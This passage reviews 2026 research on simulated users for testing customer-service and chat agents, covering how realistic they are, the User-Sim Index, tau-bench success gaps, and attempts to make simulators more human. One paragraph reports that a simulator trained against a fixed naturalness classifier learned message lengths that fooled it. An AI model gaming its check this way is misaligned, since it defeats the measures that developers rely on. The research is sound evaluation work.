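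In an invented example, an agent attempts 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. It succeeds on 90 per cent of the easy tasks and 35 per cent of the hard ones with the simulator, and on 80 and 50 per cent with people. Its overall success rate is 68 per cent in both cases, but the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

The original measure comes from machine learning, where researchers use it to check whether a classifier's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, independently adapted it to simulated customers on τ-bench's retail tasks. They set each task's difficulty by running it five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer and counting the successes, so their difficulty ratings reflect how hard the tasks are when GPT-4o plays both roles.

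For the sixth comparison, models and people rate the same conversations on a survey. The survey asks whether the agent completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it asked too many questions, how much effort its questions took to answer, whether it felt human, how smooth the conversation was, how good it was overall, and whether the customer would use it again. The researchers convert each answer to a number between 0 and 1, then average the differences between the model's answers and the person's. If a person gives the agent 2 out of 5 overall and the model gives it 4, those become 0.25 and 0.75, a difference of 0.5. The evaluation score is 100 × (1 − average difference).

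The index is the plain average of the six scores, with the calibration error turned round so that higher is better. DeepSeek-V3.1, the simulator with the highest index, scored 45.1 for style, 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for error reaction and 74.3 for its ratings. Its calibration error was 0.122, which becomes 87.8. The index is therefore:

(45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 74.3 + 87.8) / 6 = 76.0

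### People in the customer's seat

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through the research website Prolific. Participants read a task's instruction, played the customer it described in a typed chat with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then filled in the survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which produced 495 conversations and allowed the researchers to compare people with one another. The 31 simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent. They ranged from GPT-3.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro and included four small models that other researchers had trained to imitate people.

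The researchers kept only the human conversations that GPT-5 had passed for faithful role-play and thoughtful survey answers. One author labelled 51 conversations by hand and judged 40 acceptable. GPT-5 rejected six of those 40 and passed two of the other 11. Some screening makes sense with paid participants, but if GPT-5 tended to reject terse or careless customers, the people who remained were more orderly than the customers an agent will meet in real use, and the study understates the gap between simulated users and people.

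The next table compares the scores. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups with one another, and the averages in the last column are calculated from the published results.

| Part of the index | People | Best simulator | Average of 31 simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 60.8 (Qwen3-235B) | 40.2 |
| Information pattern | 97.9 | 88.9 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 71.4 |
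| Clarification | 88.0 | 83.1 (GPT-5-mini) | 62.7 |
| Error reaction | 93.5 | 88.1 (GPT-5.1) | 62.7 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 78.3 (Claude 3 Haiku) | 72.9 |
| Calibration | 93.1 | 91.2 (MiniMax-M2.5) | 79.4 |
| Whole index | 92.9 | 76.0 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 64.9 |

On the index, simulated customers differ most from people in writing style, where the average simulator falls 47 points short. It falls about 27 points short on the dimension that draws on least collaborative effort and about 25 on the one that draws on grounding theory. The best simulators come within nine and five points of people on those two dimensions, respectively.

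Some of the style gap would be easy to remove. On the subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini used a dash in 59 per cent of its turns and people used one in 1.7 per cent of theirs, which gives a Dice score of about 6. Deleting dashes until the rates matched would raise the style score by almost 12 points and the index by two, but the simulated customer would be no more like a person in what it asks for or how it responds.

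More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 on the index, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. Claude Opus 4 scored 58.4, below the small open model Qwen2.5 7B at 68.7. A higher general ranking tended to go with a higher index only among OpenAI's GPT models. A developer can't assume that a newer model will simulate customers more realistically.

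The calibration scores are less certain than the rest because the paper's two tables of full results differ, though only in calibration and the totals that depend on it. GPT-4o-mini has a calibration error of 0.382 in the main table and 0.123 in the appendix, which raises its index from 67.8 to 72.1. The index for people changes only from 92.9 to 92.7, and DeepSeek-V3.1 stays first among the models with 76.0, but several models below it change order.

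### Whether simulated customers make the test easier

The agent earned the reward in 63.6 per cent of conversations when people played the customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8 per cent of the time. Zhou, Sun and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode". The simulated customers volunteer the information the agent needs, stay cooperative when it makes mistakes and don't lose patience, so the agent never has to deal with what makes real customers difficult.

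The difference in success rates is large enough to mislead a company deciding whether to deploy an agent. The cause of the difference is less certain, because the study didn't vary one behaviour at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was closer to people than the average simulator on style, information and clarification, yet its calibration error was among the largest in the main table. Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest style scores and a fairly small calibration error. If unrealistic behaviour were the main cause of unrealistic success rates, simulators that behave less like people should tend to have larger calibration errors.

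Early disclosure in particular may not help agents succeed as much as this account suggests, at least when the agent is as strong as GPT-5.5. Jain and Sandhu found that the agent's success rate was about four points lower on average in conversations where the customer gave information too soon than in those where it didn't. The early information did save the agent some work, since successful conversations with early disclosure took about one fewer tool call.

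Some of the 14-point difference may also come from the role-play rather than the agent. A participant has to remember a stranger's order numbers, preferences and fallback plans, and if she forgets one request, the database ends up wrong and the reward is 0. A real customer returning her own kettle doesn't have this problem, and a model simulating the user has the instruction in front of it at every turn. Zhou, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that playing a customer isn't the same as having a genuine need.

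Zhou, Sun and colleagues interpret low success rates differently depending on the simulator. The agent succeeded less often with each of the four models trained to imitate people than with people, which they attribute to the models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. That is plausible, since one of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. But it also means that a success rate near the human one isn't good evidence of realism, because a simulator's confusion could offset its excessive helpfulness.

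### Simulators as raters of agents

A simulated customer can also rate the agent afterwards, which would save developers from surveying people. The study examined GPT-5.1 most closely because its ratings were about as accurate as the average model's. Asked whether the agent felt human (no, partially or yes), GPT-5.1 rated it 1.11 steps higher than people did, more than half the length of the scale. Its ratings were also 0.83 steps higher on willingness to use the agent again, on a five-step scale, and its overall scores were higher by 18 per cent of the scale. Its ratings were lower than people's only on whether the agent had completed the task, by 0.15 steps.

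The participants had waited for replies and answered the agent's questions, while GPT-5.1 had only read a transcript, so it is unsurprising that the model rated the experience more favorably. A company that asked GPT-5.1 whether customers would come back would get an overly optimistic answer.

The evaluation scores are harder to interpret. They range only from 61.6 to 78.3, and Claude 3 Haiku, one of the oldest and smallest models, has the highest. A rater that always chose an answer near the middle of each scale, without reading anything, would score at least about 45, because it would seldom be wrong by much more than half the scale. The 97.4 for people also looks too high to come from the same calculation. People who had held separate conversations about the same task would have to differ by less than 3 per cent of the scale on average, when a single step on a three-answer question is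 50 per cent. The researchers may have compared group averages, in which individual disagreements cancel out. If so, the table exaggerates how far the models' ratings fall short of people's.

### When the reward and the customer disagree

τ-bench's own reward also matched people's judgements badly. Participants judged 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful. They judged 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Unless the two figures treat partial success differently, people were about as likely to call a conversation successful when the agent had earned no reward as when it had. Their answers on efficiency, smoothness and the other questions were also nearly the same in both groups.

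Zhou, Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the reward is too narrow, and in some cases it surely is. An agent may solve the customer's problem in a way the designers didn't foresee, and a reward that requires an exact match with one database gives no credit for that. But participants couldn't see the database. If an agent says it has exchanged the lamp but has ordered the wrong one, the customer will leave satisfied and discover the mistake when the parcel arrives. The Alexa user who gave full marks to the weather in the wrong town was in the same position. Someone would have to read the 0-reward conversations one by one to find out how many of the 70.6 per cent were good solutions and how many were unnoticed failures.

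Correct refusals partly explain the disagreement in the other direction, where the agent earned the reward but the participant said it had failed. One survey answer was that the agent had failed because of a policy, which it had clearly explained, and 81 per cent of the conversations with this answer had earned a reward of 1. τ-bench deliberately includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a basic economy ticket. An agent that correctly refuses has done its job, even though the customer hasn't got what she wanted. Zhou, Sun and colleagues count such cases against the reward because it doesn't capture the customer's bad experience. It would be fairer to say that the reward measures whether the agent followed the rules, and that a company which also cares how customers feel needs a second measure.

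### What word lists and patterns miss

All four behavioural scores depend on software that recognises words but not their meaning. Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe the counts as transparent indicators, not full models of meaning. They checked their conclusion about style with a separate program that rates formality, which classified 70 per cent of simulated turns as formal, compared with 52 per cent of human turns. The conclusion is therefore supported by more than the use of dashes.

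The error-reaction score has a more serious weakness, which the paper also acknowledges. The software counts frustration, accusations and changes of approach in every turn, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. The word "instead" counts as a change of approach. In a conversation printed in the paper, a person opens by asking to return a luggage set and get the same one "in red instead". The agent hadn't done anything yet, but the software would count this as a reaction to an error. Such requests are routine in tasks about exchanging goods.

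The patterns can also miss real irritation. In another printed conversation, an agent opens the wrong airline booking, and the person eventually writes "No" and then "Wrong reservation" twice. Zhou, Sun and colleagues present this as an example of a frustrated customer, but it contains none of the kinds of wording they list for frustration ("ugh", "annoyed"), accusation ("useless", "scam") or a change of approach. GPT-4o, playing the luggage customer, wrote "Ugh, can't anything go right?", which matches the frustration list. The full word lists may be broader than the printed examples, but nobody has reported how often the software recognises a reaction correctly.

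The counts are therefore not enough to support the general claims about simulated customers and errors. GPT-4o and CoSER-8B changed approach about twice as often as people, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues describe as quietly redirecting the agent instead of complaining. But GPT-5-mini doesn't fit the description of a customer who never gets annoyed and keeps politely changing course. On the 50-task subset, which they used mainly to test a more lifelike prompt, GPT-5-mini with the standard prompt changed approach in 8 per cent of turns, compared with 12 per cent for people, and expressed emotion as often as people did (1.3 per cent).

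Front-loading, one of the information indicators, also depends on the length of the conversation. It is the share of the customer's words that fall in the first two turns. A customer who writes ten words in every turn has a front-loading rate of 67 per cent in a three-turn conversation and 25 per cent in an eight-turn one, even if she discloses nothing early in either. An agent that solves problems quickly will therefore make its customers appear to disclose too much at the start.

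The choice of agent also affects the scores. When Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test on five simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, only GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini changed places in the ranking, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's style score rose from 51.6 to 71.6. The human data still came from conversations with GPT-5.2, so its style looked more human when it and the people were talking to different agents. These results support using the index to rank simulators tested with the same agent, but not treating a score of 76 as a fixed property of DeepSeek-V3.1.

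### Breaking simulators on purpose

A measure of realism should fall when somebody makes a simulator less realistic. A different team, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) on the four behavioural dimensions of the index and three other sets of measures. They started from records of people working with agents on websites, games and other projects, and had GPT-5.6 Terra play each person twice, once normally and once with a planted fault, such as stating every requirement in the first two messages or approving broken work. They drew 100 sessions at random, compared the two versions' scores, and repeated this 200 times. They counted a fault as detected if the faulty version scored lower in nearly all the draws.

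The behavioural index detected none of the ten faults, while the other three sets detected five or six each. Front-loading, which the information dimension is supposed to measure, lowered the index by only 1.5 points on average, and the faulty version often scored higher. When the simulated users switched to another language after their first message, the index rose by 1.7 points on average. A change of writing style had the largest effect, lowering the index by 6.8 points. The faulty version scored lower in 91 per cent of the draws, but this fell short of the standard for detection.

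The comparison put the index at a disadvantage because the index was a single number, while each of the other sets contained several measures and was credited with detecting a fault if any one of them fell. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues might have detected front-loading if they had tested the information score separately. Their projects also differ from returning a parcel, and people building a game have good reasons to write long, detailed messages. The researchers themselves designed the only set that detected all ten faults, and they did so after choosing the faults.

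Approving broken work lowered the index by just 0.7 points. None of the four behavioural dimensions compares what the customer accepts with what the agent has delivered, so none of them measures this fault directly. The calibration error might have reflected it, since a customer who accepts the wrong lamp changes whether the agent earns its reward, but the test excluded that part of the index.

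## Other comparisons with real users and attempts to close the gap

Zhou, Sun and colleagues paid participants in one country to play customers on one benchmark, so their finding that simulated users are too polite and too cooperative might not hold elsewhere. In 2026, other researchers compared simulated users with people in different settings. They mostly also found simulated users too polite, but they seem to disagree about whether simulated users ask too many questions or too few.

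### Courtesy and agreement in other settings

Seshadri and colleagues also used τ-bench, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated customer, but their participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They chose 18 retail tasks, three from each of six levels of difficulty, and gave each participant four. They cut character notes such as "You are detail-oriented" from the instructions so that neither the people nor the model had a personality to act out. The simulated customer used "please", "thank you", an apology or something similar in 39.2 per cent of its turns, compared with 19.9 per cent for people overall and 24.0 per cent for the politest group of participants. Its turns were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words, while the averages for the human groups ranged from 11.2 to 14.8.

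People acting out a task written by someone else may be curter than they would be when speaking for themselves. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people speak for themselves, bringing back 530 participants from 52 countries who had described their values and preferences two years earlier. Each participant talked to four models about a topic of their choice, something they valued, something controversial, and their emotional wellbeing. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the profile that person had written. An automated grader scored both sets of user messages from 1 to 10.

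| What the grader scored | People | GPT-4o playing them |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, unwarranted agreement and seeking validation | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Treating the assistant as a social companion | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Volunteering personal values and experiences | 2.54 | 3.93 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |
| Naturalness (informal, terse, imperfect) | 7.28 | 2.27 |

About 90 per cent of the human messages got the lowest possible score for praise and agreement, so the simulated users' excess isn't limited to customer service. The simulated users also chose blander subjects, such as remote work and universal basic income, while people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news.

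This affects the assistant's behaviour too. When a person became more flattering, the assistant tended to become more flattering in its next turn (a coefficient of 0.151), whereas it became slightly less flattering when a simulated user did so (−0.084). Both effects are small, but they point in opposite directions, so a developer who used these simulated users to test whether an assistant gets drawn into mutual flattery would get the wrong answer.

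The simulated users nevertheless ranked the four assistants in the same overall order as people did. They were much worse at predicting individual preferences, and picked the participant's favourite 32.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. They also ranked the first assistant in their prompt as the best in 44.9 per cent of trials. Kirk and colleagues had shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking. A company choosing between assistants might therefore get a sound answer from simulated users, even if they represent individual people poorly.

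An average can also match people's when no individual simulated user resembles a person, which was a weakness of the User-Sim Index. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared the whole spread of behaviour instead:

1. They took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, and gave each user's goal to a simulator, which held its own conversation with an assistant.
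2. A model described how the user behaved in each conversation under six headings, such as how they made requests and how they gave background information.
3. Software converted the descriptions into vectors and sorted them into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
4. The researchers compared how real and simulated users were spread over the clusters. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the two spreads are identical.

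Real users differed from other real users with similar goals by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest of 24 simulators was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8B, which differed by 0.411. Other researchers had trained this small model on WildChat, and its training data overlapped with the test conversations, which may have made this difference smaller.

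Mehri and colleagues then looked at which behaviours Gemini 3.1 Pro got wrong when simulating users on coding. It rarely gave terse, businesslike orders as real users do, and it added thanks, greetings and farewells that real users seldom write. But it rejected proposed solutions, asked for alternatives and pointed out errors about as often as people. This suggests that a simulated user can be too polite without being too compliant, so counting polite words doesn't show whether it is too compliant.

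### Too many questions or too few

Seshadri and colleagues found that the simulated customer asked a question in 18.8 per cent of its turns, compared with 9.8 per cent for people. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *Interactive Visual Gym*, where an assistant watches somebody cook in a video game and gives advice. They compared 45 human players with simulated ones and found that questions about where something was or what to do next made up 22.1 per cent of the people's messages and 15.9 per cent of the simulated users'.

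The simulated users asked far more questions in total because they spoke much more often, 16.10 times per 100 ticks of the game clock compared with 0.39 for people. The simulated users' figure excludes periods when the software had taken control of their actions. Over the whole game, their rate was 11.70, still 30 times the human rate. Multiplying these rates by the shares above gives roughly 1.9 such questions per 100 ticks for simulated users and 0.09 for people. The simulated users also announced what they were about to do in 23.8 per cent of their messages, compared with 1.3 per cent for people.

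| Count | People | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Customer turns containing any question (Seshadri and colleagues) | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Cooks' messages asking about a location or the next action (Zheng and colleagues) | 22.1% | 15.9% |
| The same kind of question per 100 ticks, estimated | 0.09 | 1.9 |

The setting exaggerates the difference in talkativeness. People used the keyboard both to steer the cook and to type messages, so talking took time away from cooking. The software repeatedly prompted the simulated user to decide whether to speak, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that this made it talk more. People replied within ten ticks to 2 per cent of the assistant's messages, while simulated users replied to 79 per cent. A person who silently follows good advice has still understood it, and Clark counts starting the relevant next action as evidence of understanding.

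Neither study counted clarification separately. "Could you please exchange the lamp?" is a request, but it would raise a simulated customer's scores for both questions and politeness. The User-Sim study had a narrower category for asking what the agent meant, and people hardly ever did this. A simulator could therefore ask twice as many questions as people but almost never ask what the agent meant.

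### Which people the simulated user stands in for

Simulated customers may also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent, GPT-4o, completed 50.6 per cent of tasks with White participants who mainly used Standard American English and 39.4 per cent with Black participants who mainly used African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty, and it was 19 points among people aged 55 and over. The simulated customer's calibration error was 11.7 points for the White participants and 20.3 for the Black participants.

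The study can't separate dialect from race, because it recruited only these two combinations. The usual measures don't explain the difference either. The two groups wrote turns of similar length (12.6 and 12.4 words), were polite about equally often (19.1 and 19.7 per cent of turns) and asked questions about equally often (11.6 and 10.0 per cent). Simulated customers could match both groups on all three measures and still not reveal that the agent serves one group worse.

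Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulated customers make the hardest tasks look harder than they are. The agent never succeeded on these tasks with the simulated customer, but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. Some of this difference is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They picked those the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, then used the same runs as the simulated result. The agent will have failed some of these tasks by chance, so a second set of runs with the same simulated customer would probably have scored above zero. The comparison between groups of people doesn't have this problem, because the tasks for both groups came from the same pool.

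People also made more mistakes than simulated users did. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated ones, and blamed the user alone for 62.2 per cent of the human failures and 40.0 per cent of the simulated ones. This supports the suspicion that agents do worse with people partly because participants forget or misread their instructions.

### Asking the model to be less helpful

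The easiest remedy is to change the simulator's instructions. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues used what they had learned about people to write a more lifelike persona for GPT-5-mini, and tried it on 50 tasks. The simulator behaved more like people in some ways, but its User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The worse calibration explains only about two of the 6.3 points lost, so the persona must also have made the simulator less like people on other parts of the index. Zhou, Sun and colleagues regard this as a small first attempt, and it doesn't show that a better prompt would fail.

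Seshadri and colleagues made a narrower change, telling GPT-4o to use polite words no more than once or twice in a conversation. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, 6.2 for Indians and 4.2 for Kenyans, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English and 1.0 for Nigerians. They then gave the simulated customer a typical first name and a city from each country. This lowered the error for Indians by 7.9 points, raised it for Kenyans by 8.6, and hardly changed it for Nigerians.

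These shifts are hard to interpret. The polite-word instruction changed the agent's overall success rate from 50.0 to 46.7 per cent, a difference of three conversations out of 90. It also moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different level of difficulty, but with only five runs per task, a task can easily change level by chance. The results still show that removing one obvious fault doesn't reliably make a simulated customer a better predictor of how an agent will do with people.

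Mixing simulators may work better than rewriting one prompt. Mehri and colleagues randomly chose which of two models would play the user in each conversation. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 together came closer to real users than either did alone (a distance of 0.226, against 0.246 and 0.248). Pairing models that behave alike didn't help. The improvement is modest, and the mixture was still about eight times as far from real users as real users were from one another.

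### Training on what people wrote

Another approach is to train a user language model, such as UserLM-8B, on recorded conversations to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Such models sound more like people but often lose track of the task, and UserLM-8B may end a conversation before it has said everything the user wanted.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, tried to fix this with a second stage of training. They called the result UserLM-2.0. They started with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on user messages from WildChat, had it hold conversations with an assistant, and rewarded each conversation by this formula:

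reward = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the model copies out its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's requirements that the messages conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a separate classifier labels the messages as written by a real person, and 0 if not. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation after conveying every requirement and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon.

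Suppose a user has four requirements. A simulator that conveyed all four in one polished message and then stopped would score 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2 if the classifier identified it as a simulator. One that sounded natural but stopped after three requirements would score 0.75 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.55. Conveying all four naturally and then stopping would score 2.2, so a simulator does best by staying on task and sounding human.

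The classifier also has to be retrained regularly. When the researchers trained it only once, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths that fooled it, and only 11.3 per cent of the simulator's conversations passed the final test of naturalness. When they retrained it every 25 steps, 71.8 per cent passed. With no reward for naturalness, 42.0 per cent passed. Using a model judge instead of the classifier was worse than using no reward, with 14.0 or 24.5 per cent passing, depending on how the judge scored.

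Gul and colleagues called a conversation valid if it met the quality standard, ended properly, conveyed at least 80 per cent of the requirements and passed as human. The table also gives the median number of words per requirement conveyed.

| User | Requirements conveyed | Passed as human | Valid | Words per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% | 83 |
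| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 13.0% | 204 |
| SFTUser-14B | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% | 120 |
| UserLM-2.0 before the second stage | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% | 54 |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% | 59 |
| People | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% | 34 |

People used 34 words per requirement, while the simulators used from 54 to 315, with HumanLM-opinion the highest. People were briefer even though they returned to 38.8 per cent of their requirements later in the conversation. Their opening messages covered 56 per cent of what they wanted, compared with 70 to 77 per cent for two prompted models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The principle of least collaborative effort would predict this pattern if people type a rough request and use the reply to work out what else they need to say.

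UserLM-2.0 is clearly better at staying on task, but the claim that the second stage preserved its naturalness is doubtful. A conversation passes as human if any one of three classifiers labels it human. The strictest, which Gul and colleagues trained separately for each simulator, gave UserLM-2.0 an average 9.4 per cent probability of being human, down from 25.3 per cent before the second stage. A classifier trained on all the simulators together also gave it a lower probability, 36.1 per cent against 50.7. Only Pangram, a general-purpose commercial detector of AI text, rated it more human after the second stage. The second stage seems to have left traces that a classifier can learn to detect.

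UserLM-2.0 also struggles with long lists of requirements. When a user had seven, 12.6 per cent of the model's conversations were valid. Gul and colleagues trained and tested it only on ordinary chat with a single assistant, so we can't tell from its results how well it would play a τ-bench customer, who has to remember order numbers and fallback plans.

### Making the user difficult on purpose

Developers can also build the difficulties into simulated users. Luo and colleagues did this in *ClarifyMT-Bench* with simulated users who were vague, wandered off topic or refused to say more. In the cooking game, Zheng and colleagues went further by scheduling mistakes. At a set point, the software takes over the simulated user's actions and makes it commit an error, such as forgetting a step or picking up the wrong ingredient. The simulated user resumes making its own decisions once the assistant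 has noticed the mistake and the user has accepted its advice. Other instructions set the user's skill, trust in AI, working speed and tolerance for interruptions.

An audit of 55 games that people played without help found 112 errors, which included eight of the ten types of mistake that Zheng and colleagues had scheduled. The schedule doesn't reproduce how often people make each type, nor was it intended to. An agent's success rate in such a test therefore indicates how well it copes with mistakes, but can't predict how often it will succeed with ordinary users.

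The evidence that the personalities are realistic is weaker than the similarity scores suggest. People with low trust disputed the assistant's claims in 30.1 per cent of their messages, compared with 8.7 per cent for people with high trust, and simulated users showed a similar difference (36.7 and 9.3 per cent). But a model had sorted the people into trust groups by reading their conversations, so those who argued were likely to end up in the low-trust group. The similarity scores also compare only the differences between groups. On a measure of efficiency, cautious people scored 73.7 per cent and faster ones 76.0, while simulated users scored 9.9 and 11.5. The two differences are similar in size, so the similarity score is 0.82 out of 1, even though the simulated users were far less efficient.

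### Training an assistant and asking people

All of these comparisons ask whether a simulated user resembles a person. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, asked whether it helps to build a better assistant. They trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5 3B, each with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same, including the model judges that scored the conversations. They used four simulated users, all based on Qwen2.5 14B:

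- a model told to play a user;
- the same, but starting from a real person's first message;
- a role-playing model with a random personality, such as an impatient user who expects fast answers;
- SFTUser, which they had trained on the human side of WildChat.

They then had 283 people talk to the assistants and say which they preferred. The assistant trained with the plain role-player won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the untrained original, no better than chance. The one trained with SFTUser won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the assistant trained with the role-player, each with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

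The role-player had seemed to work during training, because its assistant scored higher and higher in conversations with it, but the improvement didn't carry over to people. Zheng and colleagues report a similar gain in their cooking game, where training raised a small assistant's success rate from 33.3 to 42.2 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash played the user in that test, as it had in training. In a separate test with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the user, the rate rose only from 64.4 to 67.8 per cent. Suh and colleagues' result is a reason to wait for a test with people before trusting the gain in the cooking game.

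Suh and colleagues compared all four trained assistants on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real WildChat users. Model judges checked each reply against a list of requirements.

| Simulated user in training | Requirements met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-player with a real first message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
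| Role-player with a personality | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| SFTUser | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The order matches how realistic Suh and colleagues expected each simulated user to be. The personalities added little. The assistant trained with them won 51.0 per cent of comparisons with the one trained on real first messages, which is within the margin of error. WildBench suits SFTUser because its requests come from the same service as SFTUser's training data, though not from the same conversations. The preferences of the 283 people are therefore stronger evidence than the WildBench results.

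Replacing the 14-billion-parameter role-player with a 32-billion-parameter one did not produce a detectably better assistant. But enlarging SFTUser by the same amount raised its assistant's win rate against the original from 68.4 to 75.0 per cent. Training with SFTUser helped most in creative writing, role-play and editing, where the user's reactions determine what counts as a good answer. In mathematics and coding, using SFTUser instead of the plain role-player made no significant difference.

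Likeness to human talk did predict usefulness here, at least broadly, in that simulators trained on people's own messages beat those instructed to imitate people. It is less clear which measure of likeness a developer should trust, because the measures conflict. HumanLM-opinion came within 0.001 of the best simulator on coding in Mehri and colleagues' comparison, but it scored only 46.9 on the User-Sim Index and produced valid conversations 0.2 per cent of the time in Gul and colleagues' test.

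SFTUser shows that the best simulated user for training may not be the best one for testing. In Gul and colleagues' evaluation, the version based on the 14-billion-parameter model conveyed only 60.7 per cent of the user's requirements, less than any of the prompted models. On τ-bench, an agent would lose its reward whenever a simulated customer like this forgot a request. In training, an assistant can still learn from a user who leaves things out, because real users do that too.

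## What effort and clarification measure when the user is simulated

The principle of least collaborative effort assumes that talking takes work. A customer messaging a shop has to find the words, type them, wait for the reply and read it. A model simulating the customer produces a similar transcript without most of that work, so its word and turn counts probably don't measure effort.

### What a conversation costs, and to whom

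Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of communicating. The last column of this table applies their list to a language model playing a customer in typed chat.

| Cost | Who pays | What it involves for people | What a simulated customer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Speaker | Planning and rephrasing | Computation |
| Production | Speaker | Speaking, typing or writing by hand | Computation for each word |
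| Reception | Listener | Listening or reading, and waiting while the other person composes | Computation, but no boredom |
| Understanding | Listener | Working out what the words mean, especially when context is missing | A risk of error, but no strain |
| Start-up | Both | Getting a partner's attention and opening the exchange | Nothing, since software opens it |
| Delay | Both | Pausing to plan, which a partner may misread | Nothing |
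| Asynchrony | Both | Losing the precise timing of speech | Nothing, since software enforces strict turns |
| Speaker change | Both | Handing over the turn | One more call to the model |
| Display | Both | Pointing at something or showing it | Nothing, since the chat is text only |
| Fault | Both | Mistakes, and the confusion or embarrassment they cause | A spoiled test, but no wrong parcel |
| Repair | Both | Putting mistakes right | More computation, but no annoyance |

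The developer pays for the computation, but the amount of computation doesn't vary in the same way as a person's effort. For example, people find uncommon words harder to retrieve, while a language model does roughly the same calculation for each token, common or rare.

Clark and Brennan predict that people will use whichever way of grounding takes the least joint effort in the medium they have. People use fewer words when typing than when talking, and fast typists use more words than slow ones. The length of a simulated customer's messages depends instead on its training and instructions, which may be why GPT-4o wrote so few of the very short turns that people often wrote on τ-bench.

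A short message can even take a simulator more work than a long one. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulate customers who send messages like "Book train, 2", which a person would type to save effort. Their software first writes a complete message, and a model then rewrites it, in an extra step, in the clipped style of real chat logs.

### Three turns or eight

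In one τ-bench task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* includes extracts from two attempts at this task. GPT-4o finished in three turns when playing Johnson, while a person playing him took eight.

The person and GPT-4o both began by asking to return the purifier. The agent then asked both, in the same 15 words, for a name, a ZIP code and the order number if they had it. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", and added that it didn't remember the order number. The agent found GPT-4o's order immediately, but the person got an authentication error and had to try again with what looks like an account name. When the agent later asked which order it was, the person wrote "I am not sure".

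| | Person | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's turns | 8 | 3 |
| Customer's turns printed in the paper | 4 | 3 |
| Words in the printed turns | 27 | 67 |
| Words per printed turn | 6.8 | 22.3 |

If the person's other four turns were equally short, the person typed about 54 words, fewer than GPT-4o. But the person also had to read about five more replies, and the agent had to write them. The paper paraphrases most of the agent's replies, so nobody can count the words on both sides exactly. Since Clark and Brennan count every extra turn as joint effort, GPT-4o's conversation probably took less joint effort. It also differed from the person's conversation, with under half as many user turns and more than three times as many words in each.

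When an evaluator scores an assistant, handling a return in three turns is better than in eight, provided the return goes through, because an assistant should keep effort low. Training it to match the eight turns would waste customers' time. A simulated customer should do whatever customers do, including the wasteful parts, so training it to save turns could make it a worse substitute for people.

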